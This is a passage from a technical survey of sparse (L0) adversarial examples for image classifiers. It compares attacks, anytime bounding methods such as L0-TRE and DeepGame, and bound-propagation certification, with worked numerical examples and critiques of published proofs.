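A failed attack gives no lower bound on k*. In the third row of the table, Sparse-PGD failed on 75% of the images, but Sparse-RS changed the network's decision on more than half of these with the same budget of 20 pixels. The network had been trained using Sparse-PGD, which probably made it more resistant to that attack in particular.

Combining several attacks reduces this problem but does not remove it. Sparse-AutoAttack combines Sparse-RS with both versions of Sparse-PGD and counts an image as flipped if any of them succeeds. Across 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, GRS flipped 455 images that this combination missed, and the combination flipped 263 that GRS missed. For each of these images, a strong attack failed to find an adversarial example that exists within the budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* confirms every success by running the network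 again, counting the changed pixels and checking that all values lie between 0 and 1.

Such misses are unsurprising because there are so many possible sets. A 32 × 32 image has more than 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels, and an attack with 10,000 steps tries at most 10,000 of them.

### Irreducible sets and smallest sets

One way to improve an adversarial example is to drop unnecessary changes. A set of changed inputs is irreducible if changing only some of them, to any values, cannot flip the decision. Every smallest set is irreducible, but an irreducible set can contain many more inputs than the smallest one.

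A star graph with five leaves has five edges, each joining the central vertex to a leaf. In its Vertex Cover network, the hidden unit for each leaf outputs max(0, 1 − x_centre − x_leaf).

| Inputs set to 1 | Sum of hidden units | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.5 |
| All five leaves | 0 | −0.5 |
| Any four leaves | 1 | 0.5 |
| The centre only | 0 | −0.5 |

Changing all five leaves flips the decision. If we restore any leaf to 0, its hidden unit outputs 1 again and the original decision returns, so the five changes form an irreducible set. But changing the centre alone also flips the decision, so k* is 1. With 784 inputs, the same construction has an irreducible set of 783 changes.

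A search whose current set is the five leaves can reach the centre only by adding a change, so a procedure that only drops changes can never get there. If it starts with all six inputs and discards the centre first, it will keep all five leaves.

Good attacks avoid this trap. The smallest L2 change that brings the margin to 0 raises the centre to 0.75 and each leaf to 0.15. Carlini and Wagner's attack multiplies each input's change by its gradient, which gives 3.75 for the centre and 0.15 for a leaf, so it discards leaves first. σ-zero finds the answer in one iteration. The gradient for the centre is five times that for a leaf, so step 2 raises the centre to 1 and each leaf to 0.2, and the threshold of 0.3 removes the leaves.

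On a harder case, the Set Cover network with 1,023 columns, the greedy attack ended with ten changes, although the minimum, k*, is 2. None of the ten can be dropped, because each covers elements that the others miss.

Carlini and Wagner describe the set that their L0 attack finds as minimal but possibly not minimum. It may not even be minimal, because the attack stops when the L2 attack it relies on fails, and that failure doesn't prove that the remaining pixels are insufficient. σ-zero doesn't guarantee a minimal set either. It removes changes because they are small and never tests whether the decision would stay flipped without a particular change. The slope of its surrogate is also about 10,000 times lower for a change of 1 than for a change of 0.02, so the method does little to undo a large change that has become unnecessary.

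Restoring the changes one at a time takes only one run of the network per change, but it does not prove that a set is irreducible. Suppose the margin is 0.9 − x₁ − x₂ and an attack has raised both inputs from 0 to 0.5. Restoring either input undoes the flip, but raising x₁ alone to 1 would also have flipped the decision. To prove that a set is irreducible, we have to solve a verification problem for each change we might drop, covering every value of the other changed inputs.

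### Measuring attacks against the true minimum

Benchmarks often compare attacks with each other. The optimality score in *AttackBench* (2024) compares an attack's results over all budgets with the best result any tested attack found on each image. On one network, σ-zero scored 97.2%, the better of two versions of FMN scored 87.5%, and an L0 version of projected gradient descent scored 51%.

A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better. If k* is 7 and every attack returns 14, they all score 100% on that image.

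Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the same kind of score to build combinations of attacks. Their largest L0 combination uses up to 12,000 forward or backward passes through the network per image. Of these, 8,500 go to σ-zero, including restarts from random points and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse changes, the score rose from 91.1% with a 4,000-pass combination to 98.2% with the 12,000-pass one, so longer searches were still finding adversarial examples with fewer changes. Pintor and Biggio, who helped develop σ-zero, also worked on both benchmarks, but *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives an outside comparison at fixed limits on the number of changed pixels.

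A stricter test needs the exact minimum. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed it for the L1 and L∞ distances with the Reluplex verifier. They took 10 MNIST images and searched for the nearest adversarial example with each of the 9 wrong labels, for a total of 90 searches per network and distance. They used a small network, with three layers of 24 hidden units, because Reluplex could not handle large ones.

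Each search began with an adversarial example from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its distance from the original input was an upper bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example. Reluplex then checked whether a closer example existed within a chosen distance. If it found one, the upper bound fell, and if it proved none existed, the lower bound rose. Carlini and colleagues repeated this until the two bounds were within 0.001 of each other. The table covers the searches that finished. Its last column averages the improvements in the individual searches, so it can't be calculated from the two average distances.

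| Training | Distance | Searches finished | Average for the attack | Average true minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the six finished L1 searches on the ordinary network as too few to support a conclusion. They judge the attack near-optimal on the other finished searches. The unfinished searches could have larger gaps, since nobody knows their true minimums.

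Some errors were also much larger than the averages. In many searches the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. If the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly for others too. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. It reached the true minimum if it started with a small step in the right direction, but random first steps did not help much.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that later exact methods by Tjeng and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues are faster than this one.

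The 2017 results do not carry over to L0, because L1 and L∞ attacks do not have to choose a limited set of inputs to change. L0 error is also measured in whole changes, so an attack that returns 5 when k* is 4 is already 25% too high. Measuring the error in this example on a trained network requires proving that no set of three pixels can flip the decision.

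## What do anytime methods guarantee about their upper and lower bounds?

An anytime method computes lower and upper bounds on k* and keeps improving them until they meet or the user stops it. After a minute, it might have proved that no set of two or fewer changes flips the decision and found an adversarial example with nine changes, so k* lies between 3 and 9. After an hour, the range might be 4 to 6. Every range must contain k*, no range may be wider than the one before it, and with enough time the range must shrink to a single number.

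An anytime method can easily keep the range between its bounds from widening by remembering the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound so far. Any adversarial example gives a valid upper bound, so the main difficulty is producing valid lower bounds. The range can't always close quickly, because computing k* is NP-hard.

Ruan and colleagues designed an anytime method for L0 and describe it as the first efficient algorithm for this distance. They call their tool L0-TRE in the longer version of their paper and DeepTRE in the shorter one.

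### One round of the search

The search runs in rounds, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and round t considers changes to exactly t pixels. It uses the network's confidence in each class, which comes from rescaling the scores so that they are positive and add up to 1. Each round goes as follows:

1. List every set of t pixels.
2. For each set, try every combination of 1/ε values per pixel and leave all other pixels alone. If ε is 0.25, each pixel takes four values.
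3. Run the network on all the resulting images. For each set, record the image on which the confidence in the original class is lowest, and how far the confidence fell.
4. Sort the sets from the largest drop to the smallest.
5. Check the label of the image recorded for the top set. If the label has changed, conclude that k* is t and stop. If it hasn't, conclude that no t changes flip the decision, which raises the lower bound on k* to t + 1.
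6. For the upper bound, apply the changes recorded for the top set, then add those for the second set, and continue until the label changes.
7. Remove any of these changes that the flip doesn't need.

Ruan and colleagues report the number of changes they consider safe, so their lower bound after step 5 is t rather than t + 1. They process many test images together and define the network's global robustness as the average maximum safe radius. This average can be high even if a single change flips the network's decision on some images.

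Step 7 is hard to reconstruct from the published definition. Taken literally, the formula holds the changed pixels at their original values and searches for changes elsewhere, which would remove nothing. The proofs instead describe an exhaustive search for a smaller set among the changed pixels, which is what step 7 requires.

Round t uses C(n, t) · (1/ε)ᵗ network evaluations. The table gives this number for a 28 × 28 image with four values per pixel.

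| Round | Sets of pixels | Combinations of values per set | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 4 | 3,136 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 16 | 4.9 million |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 64 | 5.1 billion |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 256 | 4.0 × 10¹² |

Ruan and colleagues count step 3 as a single query to the network because they stack all the images into one array (a tensor), which a graphics processor can handle in parallel. The processor still has to evaluate every image. Parallel processing made their tool 38 times faster on an MNIST network and 93 times faster on a CIFAR-10 network. But round 2 takes about 1,600 times as much work as round 1, and round 3 about 1,000 times as much as round 2. Their experiments therefore stop at round 2 for full-size digits and round 1 for ImageNet photographs. They reach round 3 only on digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, where that round takes 79 million evaluations per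 image.

The paper claims that if the method returns a lower bound of l, no change of up to l pixels flips the decision. It also claims that the upper bounds never increase from one round to the next and eventually reach the maximum safe radius, and that the gap between the bounds shrinks to zero in finite time. The claim about lower bounds matters most because it separates the method from an attack, but it does not hold for the algorithm as published.

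### Why testing the top set is not enough

Step 5 tests only the set that causes the largest drop in the original class's confidence. With three or more classes, a set that causes a smaller drop can still flip the decision, as the table shows.

| Image | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Drop in class 1 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | 0.85 |
| After changing set A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
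| After changing set B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

Changing set A, which ranks first, leaves the label at class 1, so the method raises the lower bound. But changing set B gives class 2 the highest confidence, so the decision does flip within the budget.

Even a linear classifier with two pixels can produce these numbers. Let both pixels start at 0, let A be the first pixel and B the second, and let each class's score be a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. With suitable weights, raising either pixel to 1 gives exactly the confidences in the table, and no smaller change to that pixel lowers the confidence in class 1 further. If the grid includes the value 1, the search goes wrong as follows. In round 1, it tests the first pixel, sees no flip and concludes that k* is at least 2. In round 2, it raises both pixels, the confidences become 0.06, 0.86 and 0.09, and it concludes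 that k* is exactly 2. The true value is 1. (Pruning in step 7 may find the one-pixel change, which would leave the lower bound above the upper bound.)

The proof in the longer paper assumes that if some set flips the decision, the set with the largest drop must flip it too. This is true with two classes, because the label changes exactly when the confidence falls below 1/2. With more classes, finding no flip in step 5 rules one out among the tested images only if the lowest confidence is still above 1/2. Below that, another class may have a higher confidence than the original one in some image the method never checks.

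Ranking by margin fixes the test, because if the lowest margin over all tested images is positive, none of them flips the decision. The margin also has to replace the confidence in step 3, because one set of pixels can contain both an image like A's and an image like B's. These changes need no extra runs of the network, since each run already produces the scores of all the classes. Both published versions of the paper contain the original test.

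### What lies between the grid values

The margin repair makes the test correct for the images the search tries, but a pixel can also take values between those on the grid. To cover these values, we need the margin to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a limit on how quickly it can change. Suppose the margin changes by at most K · r when no pixel moves by more than r. If every possible pixel value is within ε/2 of a grid value, the true lowest margin is at most K · ε/2 below the lowest margin on the grid.

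Ruan and colleagues prove an error bound of this kind for grid search, but their lower-bound test accepts the grid result without subtracting this bound. Another theorem in their paper equates the largest drop on the grid with the largest possible drop.

Here is a case in which this matters. Suppose the margin depends on a single pixel,

m(x) = 8|x − 0.5| − 0.5,

and the pixel starts at 1, where the margin is 3.5. Two ReLU units are enough to compute this function. With ε = 0.25, the grid values might be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The lowest margin among them is 0.5, so the test finds no flip. But at x = 0.5 the margin is −0.5, and any value between about 0.44 and 0.56 flips the decision. Here K is 8 and the possible error is 8 · 0.125 = 1, which is larger than 0.5, so a test that subtracted the error would not have certified the image.

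The four grid values in the example are the only four that come within 0.125 of every number between 0 and 1, but they leave out 0 and 1, the most damaging values in a linear classifier. Four evenly spaced values that include 0 and 1 are a third apart, so the error can be as large as K/6. The robustness evaluations on digits use ε = 0.25 or 0.3, and those on ImageNet use 0.3. When ε = 0.3, 1/ε is not a whole number.

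With both repairs, round t has three possible results. Let m be the lowest margin on the grid:

- If m is negative, some set of t changes flips the decision, so k* is at most t.
- If m is greater than K · ε/2, no set of t changes flips it, so k* is at least t + 1.
- Otherwise the grid is too coarse to tell, and the search has to repeat the round with a smaller ε.

If the true lowest margin is μ, any ε below 2|μ|/K settles the round. With K = 8 and μ = 0.1, for example, each pixel needs about 40 values, and checking all pairs in a 784-pixel image takes roughly 500 million evaluations instead of 4.9 million. Refining the grid only where the margin is low would avoid many of these evaluations, and branch-and-bound verifiers use a similar idea.

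We don't need the Lipschitz constant if the attacker has to submit an ordinary 8-bit greyscale image. Each pixel then has only 256 possible values, so trying them all gives an exact answer. For a 28 × 28 image, round 1 takes 200,704 evaluations, which is fast, but round 2 takes about 2 × 10¹⁰.

### Convergence by exhausting the sets

After these repairs, the search stops in round k* at the latest, unless the lowest margin in some round is exactly zero. By then it has tried every set of up to k* pixels. If k* is 10 for a 28 × 28 image and the search tries four values per pixel, round 10 alone takes about 2.4 × 10²⁸ evaluations. The guarantee of convergence in finite time therefore rests only on the number of sets being finite. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the exact value may be impractical for large networks.

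The proof that the gap between the bounds closes lets t increase to the number of pixels, n, where both bounds equal n. It does not show that the gap closes at any smaller t.

The upper bounds are valid in every round, but the proof that they never increase has a gap. The proof assumes that a set that lowers the confidence more than another also leads to an adversarial example with fewer changes, which isn't necessarily true. The method can avoid this problem by keeping the adversarial example with the fewest changes found so far.

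This still doesn't make the upper bound improve strictly in every round, contrary to what Ruan and colleagues claim. In the padded 3-SAT network with 784 inputs and k* = 3, changing one or two inputs never lowers the margin, so the search has no useful ranking in the first two rounds. It may find nothing better than changing all the padding inputs until round 3, when its 5.1 billion evaluations include the right three inputs.

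### Reading the reported results

The most detailed experiment uses a small network and 5,300 images of digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The method's estimate for each image is the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds. The average estimate was 1.97 after round 1 and 2.1 at the end, a difference of less than 7%. Ruan and colleagues see this as evidence that a first round that takes little computation gives a good approximation to an NP-hard problem.

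The error on a single image can be much larger than the average. For one digit, chosen as a particularly hard case, round 1 found an upper bound of 27. The paper gives the uncertainty radius as 26 after round 1 and 1 after round 2. It defines the radius as half the width of the range, but 26 is the full width from 1 to 27. If the second figure is also a full width, the range after round 2 was 2 to 3, so two changes seemed safe and three were enough to flip the decision. In that case, the first upper bound was nine times the second, and the first midpoint was 14.

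Midpoints are likely to be close on this network because its decisions flip after so few changes. After round 1, the lower end of the range is always 0 or 1, so an average midpoint of 1.97 implies an average upper bound between about 2.9 and 3.9, which leaves little room for error. Both gaps in the lower-bound test can also cause it to miss adversarial examples, so the final average of 2.1 may be too high.

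The midpoints are much less informative for ImageNet. The paper compares five networks on one photograph after round 1 and gives a local robustness of 2 for AlexNet and 15 for VGG-16. AlexNet's bounds had already met. If VGG-16's figure is a midpoint, as the definition implies, its lower bound was at most 1 and its upper bound was about 29. Even if the lower-bound test was right, k* for VGG-16 could be anything from 2 to 29, so VGG-16 might be no more robust than AlexNet on this image.

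Ruan and colleagues also conclude from this photograph that deeper networks of the same family are less robust, since VGG-19 scored below VGG-16 and ResNet-101 below ResNet-50. But the comparison mostly reflects how well the heuristic in step 6 worked on each network, because the networks' lower bounds could differ by at most 1.

A comparison of seven MNIST architectures has a stronger basis because it used 1,000 images and two rounds. The least accurate network, at 97.75%, appeared more robust than the most accurate one, at 99.41%. The networks also differed in depth and layer types. The experiment used only one trained network per architecture, so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from chance differences in training.

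### A game between two players

Several of the same researchers built another anytime tool, DeepGame, which explicitly uses a Lipschitz constant. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) describes the search for an adversarial example as a game in which two players take turns. Player I chooses a feature, a group of pixels such as the sky or a cat. Player II then raises or lowers one input number in that feature by a fixed step τ. The game ends when the network returns a chosen wrong label or when the image is more than a preset distance d from the original. The result is the distance between the final image and the original.

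Player II always tries to minimize this distance. If Player I does too, the two cooperate, and optimal play leads to the nearest adversarial example reachable in steps of size τ. The features don't change this minimum distance, because the players can switch between them, but they do affect the order in which a search tries the pixels.

If Player I instead wants the distance to be large, the game tests whether restricting changes to a well-chosen feature protects the image. In a picture of a cat used by Wu and colleagues, changing two pixels is enough to flip the decision if they can be anywhere. If all the changes must be within one feature, the attacker needs three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. Restricting changes to the grass therefore protects the image from an attacker who can change at most four pixels.

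The guarantees apply to L1, L2 and L∞, but Wu and colleagues state that their results do not generalise to L0, the pixel count used in this example. The grid argument relies on every image being close to some grid point. In L0, changing a pixel from 0.12 to 0.125 counts the same as changing it from 0 to 1, so an image can be at distance n from every grid point even if all its pixels are almost equal to grid values. Ruan and colleagues' method avoids this problem by using L0 only to choose the pixels. An ordinary L∞ grid is enough for the values of those pixels, provided the test subtracts the Lipschitz error.

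### DeepGame's grid guarantee

The images that the players can reach form a grid with spacing τ. The greatest distance from any image to its nearest grid point, r, depends on how we measure distance:

| Distance | r for n inputs | r for n = 784 and τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | nτ/2 | 3.92 |
| L2 | √n · τ/2 | 0.14 |
| L∞ | τ/2 | 0.005 |

Wu and colleagues assume that each class's confidence has a known Lipschitz constant for the chosen distance. Let K be the largest sum of two classes' constants, so the margin changes by at most K times the distance moved. Their own version is slightly finer and keeps the constants separate. They prove that if the margin is at least K · r at every grid point in the region, the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid exceeds the true minimum by at most r.

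But a region that contains an adversarial example almost never meets this condition. On the straight line from the original image to the adversarial example, there is a point where the original class ties with another. Some grid point lies within r of the tie, so its margin is at most K · r, while the theorem requires it to be at least K · r. Both can hold only if the tie is as far from the grid as possible and the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way to it. Making τ smaller doesn't help, because r shrinks at the same rate.

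The theorem is therefore mainly useful for certifying regions without adversarial examples. We can get a lower bound by enlarging the region until it reaches a grid point whose margin is at most K · r. Every smaller region is safe, because no image in it is far enough from a grid point for the decision to flip. A smaller τ improves the bound because the region can extend closer to the decision boundary.

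Wu and colleagues show that the time to solve the game is polynomial in d/τ but exponential in the number of inputs. With τ = 0.01, a greyscale image of 784 pixels has more than 10¹⁵⁶⁸ grid points, so DeepGame explores only part of the game at any time.

### Bounds from partial tree searches

For upper bounds, DeepGame uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from programs that play board games. The original image is the root of a tree, and each possible move leads to a new branch. Each iteration proceeds in four stages:

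1. Move down the tree to a leaf, favouring moves that have led to nearby adversarial examples and moves that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add the leaf's possible next moves to the tree.
3. From each new position, play random moves until the game ends.
4. Pass the resulting distance back up to the root, and save the image if it is the closest adversarial example so far.

The saved image always gives a valid upper bound, but this bound is certain to be the best on the grid only once the search has explored the whole tree. For small images, Wu and colleagues put the tree's size at roughly 1,000²⁰, so they stop the search after a time limit or a set number of iterations without improvement.

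DeepGame uses A* search to compute lower bounds in the cooperative game. For each partly changed image, A* estimates the total distance to an adversarial example by adding the distance already covered to a guess at the remaining distance. It always continues from the image with the smallest estimate. The guess must be admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining distance. Dividing the current margin by K gives such a guess. For example, if the margin is 0.6 and K is 2, the image has to move by at least another 0.3 before its label can change.

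Adding the two distances works for L1 as long as no step undoes an earlier one, but it can overestimate an L2 distance. Suppose one pixel has moved by 1 and another still has to move by 1. The sum is 2, but the L2 distance from the original image will be √2, or about 1.41. The search could therefore stop at an adversarial example that isn't the closest. Using √(a² + b²) as the estimate, where a and b are the two distances, avoids this. The new estimate can still fail on paths that undo earlier steps, but the search can leave those paths out because every grid point is reachable without them.

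A related problem affects the lower bound that DeepGame returns before the search finishes. After exploring every sequence of up to s steps, it uses the distance at that depth, assuming that all images at the same depth are equally far from the original. In L2, however, two steps on one pixel give a distance of 2τ, while one step on each of two pixels gives 1.41τ. For grid points, √(s + 1) · τ is always a safe bound, because a point that needs at least s + 1 steps can't be closer than that. The Lipschitz check still has to cover the images between grid points.

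In the competitive game, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning instead of A*, which no longer applies because the players' aims conflict. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot change the result because the other player already has a better alternative.

### How far apart the bounds stay

For one MNIST digit, Wu and colleagues report an L2 upper bound of 2.84 after a few iterations and a lower bound of 0.012. The upper bound was more than 200 times the lower one, and the true minimum could be almost anywhere between them. An iteration of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes. Iterations of A* also took minutes at first, but could take hours once the tree had grown.

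The range was narrower in the competitive game for a CIFAR-10 image of a ship, which DeepGame divided into ten features. Over three iterations, the upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 to 1.75, while the lower bound was 0.48. At an L2 distance above 1.75, an attacker could flip the decision no matter which feature Player I chose.

Wu and colleagues also found that the gap between the bounds widened as they let the players change more features. They increased the number of features from two to ten on the same MNIST digit, with the search fixed at 10 iterations for the upper bound and 1,000 for the lower bound.

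DeepGame also works as an L0 attack, but only after a modification that gives up the lower bound. Wu and colleagues enlarge the guess at the remaining distance so that the search moves faster towards likely adversarial examples. The guess may then be too high, so the result is not guaranteed to be minimal. They compared this version with other tools on 1,000 test images from each dataset, counting only correctly classified images. The table gives the average number of changed pixels and the average time per image.

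| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 (4.06 s) | 2.86 (5.12 s) |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 7.07 (17.06 s) | 3.52 (15.61 s) |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 (0.17 s) | 2.62 (0.25 s) |
| JSMA | 33.86 (3.16 s) | 19.61 (0.79 s) |

Ruan and colleagues appear to report the same comparison. They call their MNIST result comparable to DeepGame's and Carlini and Wagner's, and say that their approach dominates all existing ones for L0. The figures from Wu and colleagues support the claim of dominance only for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, L0-TRE was about 24 times faster than DeepGame but changed 78% more pixels on average. L0-TRE used only round 1 in this comparison, with two values per pixel, so further rounds would probably have helped.

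Small upper bounds are informative even without a matching lower bound. Wu and colleagues tested the network that won a public challenge to recognise traffic lights in dashboard photographs. Each image has 37,632 input numbers, and changing an average of 4.85 of them changed the label. For one red light, changing a single pixel made the network classify it as green with 90% confidence. They also took about 500 images that the network did not label green and got it to label all of them green, with an average L0 distance of 3.23.

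Dividing the margin by a rate of change can also give a lower bound for L0. Let B be the most that changing one pixel can lower the margin, whatever values the other pixels have. If the margin starts at 0.85 and B is 0.2, four changes lower it by at most 0.8, so k* is at least 5. This argument covers every set of pixels without listing them, and it still holds if B is overestimated. The bound is often weak because it assumes that every change lowers the margin by B. For the five-input linear classifier solved by sorting, the margin is 4.8 and B is 5, so the lower bound on k* is only 1, while the true value is 3.

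## How can one calculation cover every choice of changed inputs?

Bound propagation usually gives better lower bounds on k* than dividing the margin by the most that one pixel can lower it, because it uses more of the network's structure. It builds a linear function that never exceeds the margin on any allowed input. Sorting then gives the exact minimum of that function over every set of up to k pixels at once, as it does for a linear classifier. If the minimum is positive, changing up to k pixels cannot flip the decision.

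### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Suppose we know that the weighted sum z of a hidden unit always lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit always outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Both cases are already linear. If l is negative and u is positive, two straight lines enclose the output:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. A common rule sets α to 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise.

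A full pass through the network goes as follows:

1. Compute the range of every unit in the first hidden layer. Their weighted sums are already linear functions of the inputs.
2. Use these ranges to draw the two lines for each ReLU.
3. Write the sum of a unit in the next layer in terms of the previous layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. Do the reverse for an upper bound.
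4. Continue back to the input, then find the smallest or largest value of the resulting linear function over all allowed inputs.
5. Repeat this for every later layer and finally for the margin over each rival class.

We use the attacker's budget only when we minimise or maximise a linear function over the allowed inputs, so we need to change only that calculation to adapt the method to L0.

### From a box to the k largest contributions

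Most verifiers assume that the allowed images form a box, in which each pixel has its own range and can vary independently. This suits L∞ but is useless for L0. Even if only one pixel may change, it can be any pixel and take any value, so the smallest box that contains all the allowed images is the whole input space. That space contains images of every class, so no sound verifier can certify it.

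The L0 version minimises the linear function over the allowed images themselves. Define a pixel's contribution as the most that changing this pixel can lower the function g. For a colour pixel, we again add up the drops from its three values. Then

minimum of g = g(original input) − the sum of the k largest contributions.

The maximum is calculated the same way, using the largest rises instead of the drops. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extend the idea to colour pixels and to inputs with any range. They credit the original idea to Chiang and colleagues and to the developers of auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation tool.

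Extending the method to colour by counting whole pixels makes the bound tighter. According to Deng and colleagues, auto_LiRPA counts individual numbers, so it needs a budget of three to cover one changed colour pixel. Suppose three pixels can each lower g by 3 through their red values alone. A budget of three numbers lets all three red values change, which allows a drop of 9, although changing one pixel can lower g by only 3.

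A network from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen shows the difference between the two calculations. It has three inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

z₁ = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃

z₂ = −4x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃

m = 8 + 2·max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂)

The original input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and the budget allows two inputs to change. At the original input, z₁ is 3.95, z₂ is 3.15 and m, which we can treat as the margin, is 12.75. Changing the three inputs can lower z₁ by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The box calculation subtracts all three drops and gets a lower bound of −12 on z₁, while the L0 calculation subtracts only the two largest and gets −10.6.

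| | Box | Two largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Range of z₁ | −12 to 12 | −10.6 to 9.55 |
| Range of z₂ | −9 to 9 | −7 to 7.95 |
| Lower bound on m | −1 | 0.05 |

For the L0 bound on m, the first unit has a positive weight, so we use its lower line, which is 0 by the common rule. The second unit has a negative weight, so we use its upper line, 7.95(z₂ + 7)/14.95. Substituting both gives approximately

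m ≥ 4.28 + 2.13x₁ − 1.06x₂ − 1.60x₃.

The right-hand side is 2.60 at the original input. The inputs can lower it by 1.49, 1.06 and 0.56. Subtracting the two largest drops from 2.60 leaves 0.05, so the margin stays positive whichever two inputs change.

This bound happens to be exact, since setting x₁ to −1 and x₂ to 1 brings the margin to 0.05. Changing all three inputs, to (−1, 1, 5/7), gives a margin of −1/7 and flips the decision. So k* is 3, and one pass with a budget of two proves the best possible lower bound, k* ≥ 3. The box calculation had to fail because the box contains an input that flips the decision.

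### The shape of the allowed changes

The set of inputs within L0 distance k is not convex, but a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe this hull exactly. Earlier work on word substitutions used a looser shape and described working with the hull as infeasible.

They describe the convex hull by measuring how far each pixel has moved as a fraction of how far it could have moved in the same direction. If a value can range from −1 to 1, moving it from 0.7 to 0.3 uses 0.4 of the available 1.7, a fraction of 0.235. Moving it from 0 to 0.3 uses 0.3 of the available 1, a fraction of 0.3. A colour pixel has three values, and its fraction is the largest of the three. The hull consists of all inputs in the box whose pix

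els' fractions add up to at most k.

Every input with at most k changed pixels meets this condition, because each changed pixel has a fraction of at most 1. The conditions describe a convex set, so the hull can't extend beyond it. For the other direction, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that every corner of this set changes at most k pixels. A corner is a point that does not lie midway between two other points of the set. With a budget of two, for example, the point (1, 0.4, 0.6) is midway between (1, 0.2, 0.8) and (1, 0.6, 0.4), so it isn't a corner. The same argument works whenever the fractions add up to k and one of them is strictly between 0 and 1. Because k is a whole number, at least one other fraction must be too, and we can shift a small amount from either one to the other. If the total is below k, we can move a single such fraction up or down. Every fraction at a corner is therefore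 0 or 1, and at most k of them are 1.

Without the box, the condition on the fractions describes a polytope (a solid with flat faces) that resembles an L1 ball. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compare its volume with the hull's. For n greyscale pixels and a budget of k, the polytope has kⁿ/n! times the volume of the box. The hull fills a fraction of the box equal to the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to at most k. With three pixels and a budget of two, the polytope has 4/3 of the box's volume and the hull has 5/6, so the polytope is 60% larger than the hull. With 784 pixels and a budget of five, the hull fills less than one part in 10¹³⁰⁰ of the box, and the polytope is larger than the hull by less than one part in 10⁷⁰.

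The polytope has almost the same volume but gives much weaker bounds, because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner. The regions near the corners take up almost no volume, but at a corner a single pixel uses the entire budget and moves k times as far as the box allows. In the small network, x₃ would go from 0.65 to −2.65. Minimising over the polytope subtracts k times the largest contribution, which gives −19.15 for z₁ and −0.75 for the margin, so the proof fails.

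Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested all three calculations on three MNIST networks, with one image per network. They allowed changes only within random sets of up to 200 pixels and tried 500 sets of each size. The k largest contributions always certified at least as many sets as the box, and often more, especially for small budgets or large sets. The polytope did worse than the box for budgets above four.

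### How large a budget one pass can certify

A single pass often fails when any pixel in the image may change, even with a budget of one. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran this pass on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks and used an exact verifier to find which images were robust to any one-pixel change. Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothing. Networks with PGD in their names had adversarial training.

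| Network | Images robust to one changed pixel | Certified by one pass |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (6×200 PGD) | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmallPGD | 61 | 0 |

The single pass certified 230 of the 692 robust images. It missed only three on the fully connected network but certified none on four of the other networks. Deng and colleagues also consider its bounds too loose to certify images at larger budgets.

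One cause is the error in the lines that bound each ReLU, which grows as a larger budget widens the ranges. The upper line is furthest from the true output at z = 0, where the error is −lu/(u − l). The table gives this error for the two units in the small network.

| Budget | Range of z₁ | Largest error | Range of z₂ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.95 | 0 | 3.15 | 0 |
| 1 | −7.6 to 6.95 | 3.6 | −2.05 to 5.95 | 1.5 |
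| 2 | −10.6 to 9.55 | 5.0 | −7 to 7.95 | 3.7 |
| 3 | −12 to 12 | 6.0 | −9 to 9 | 4.5 |

With a budget of two, these errors did no harm because the lines in use touch the true outputs at the worst input. In a larger network, some units will almost always be at points where the lines are inaccurate. The errors then widen the ranges in the next layer, which makes the lines there even less accurate.

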